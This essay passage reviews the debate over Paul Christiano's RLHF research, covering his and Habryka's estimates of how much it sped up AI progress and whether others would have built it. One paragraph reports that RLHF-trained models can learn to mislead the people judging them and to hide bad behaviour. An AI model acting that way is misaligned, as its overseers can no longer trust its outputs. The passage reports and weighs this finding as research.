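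Christiano argued that getting RLHF to work would change that. Researchers could then gain practical experience and study real failures instead of imagined ones. They could also build on the same machinery for more ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides to help a person judge an answer.

The main objection to RLHF is that it made AI more useful and profitable, which brought dangerous systems closer. Christiano replied that RLHF mattered little to profits at the time and that others would have developed it anyway. He also thought that if it had been held back, people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Another commenter answered that it would be better still if people then decided not to rush.

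In a footnote he added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. But the estimate covers only his own contribution, including his part in early language model training, rather than RLHF as a whole.

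He and Habryka also argued about the effect of ChatGPT. Habryka estimated that it had added about $10 billion to AI investment, which Christiano first called unreasonable. It turned out that Habryka was counting total AI investment at $200 to $500 billion a year, so the increase was only 2 to 5%, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. They still disagreed about what it meant:

| | Christiano | Habryka |
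|---|---|---|
| How far ChatGPT's release brought powerful AI forward | 1 to 4 weeks | 8 to 16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | Small, since imitation would have worked nearly as well | At least half |
| Would others have used RLHF anyway? | Very likely, including Schulman | Doubtful |

Habryka's figures imply that RLHF sped things up by at least 4 to 8 weeks. His estimate is higher partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards artificial general intelligence. He worried even more about Google and Microsoft joining a race, since he thought they were less careful than the leading AI laboratories and would make regulation harder. Nobody can know what would have happened in 2022 without ChatGPT, so these estimates mostly reflect how much each person thinks a single product can change.

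There is some evidence about whether others would have used RLHF. Habryka wrote that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had built its own RLHF system. He excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. But DeepMind had presented Sparrow two months before ChatGPT. Habryka could fairly reply that Irving's move makes DeepMind a poor independent example too, but DeepMind had also helped develop the method in 2017, so by 2022 RLHF no longer depended on OpenAI.

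Another critic argued that Christiano's work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner and in a different way still matters, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. But there is a tension in his defence, because the more certain it is that others would have built RLHF, the less credit he can take for the research it made possible.

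Critics also say that RLHF hides problems. A model that has learned to avoid bad-looking behaviour may still behave badly in ways people don't notice, and its makers may stop looking for deeper solutions. Christiano doubted that leaving the obvious faults in place would have led to deeper solutions, because companies would have tried many other quick fixes first. He also expected RLHF to produce realistic examples of models misleading the people who judge them. Wen and colleagues found such examples in 2024, which supports his view that RLHF is useful for research. The finding also supports his critics, because companies had by then been selling chatbots trained this way for more than a year.

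Christiano thinks the most compelling argument against his work is about timing. Most of the methods meant to follow RLHF didn't work well with GPT-3 and only seemed to start working with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to show interesting results on one of the smaller GPT-3 models, but he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to build RLHF and spent those years on something else. This objection seems more serious to me than the weeks of acceleration, because it reduces the main benefit he claimed.

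In 2024 Schulman told Patel that RLHF "does feel very safe", because the model is only trying to write a message that people like. He was more cautious about training models to complete long tasks with tools, where a model might have reasons to take steps that make no sense to people. On this view, RLHF may have affected safety most through the investment and competition that ChatGPT set off.
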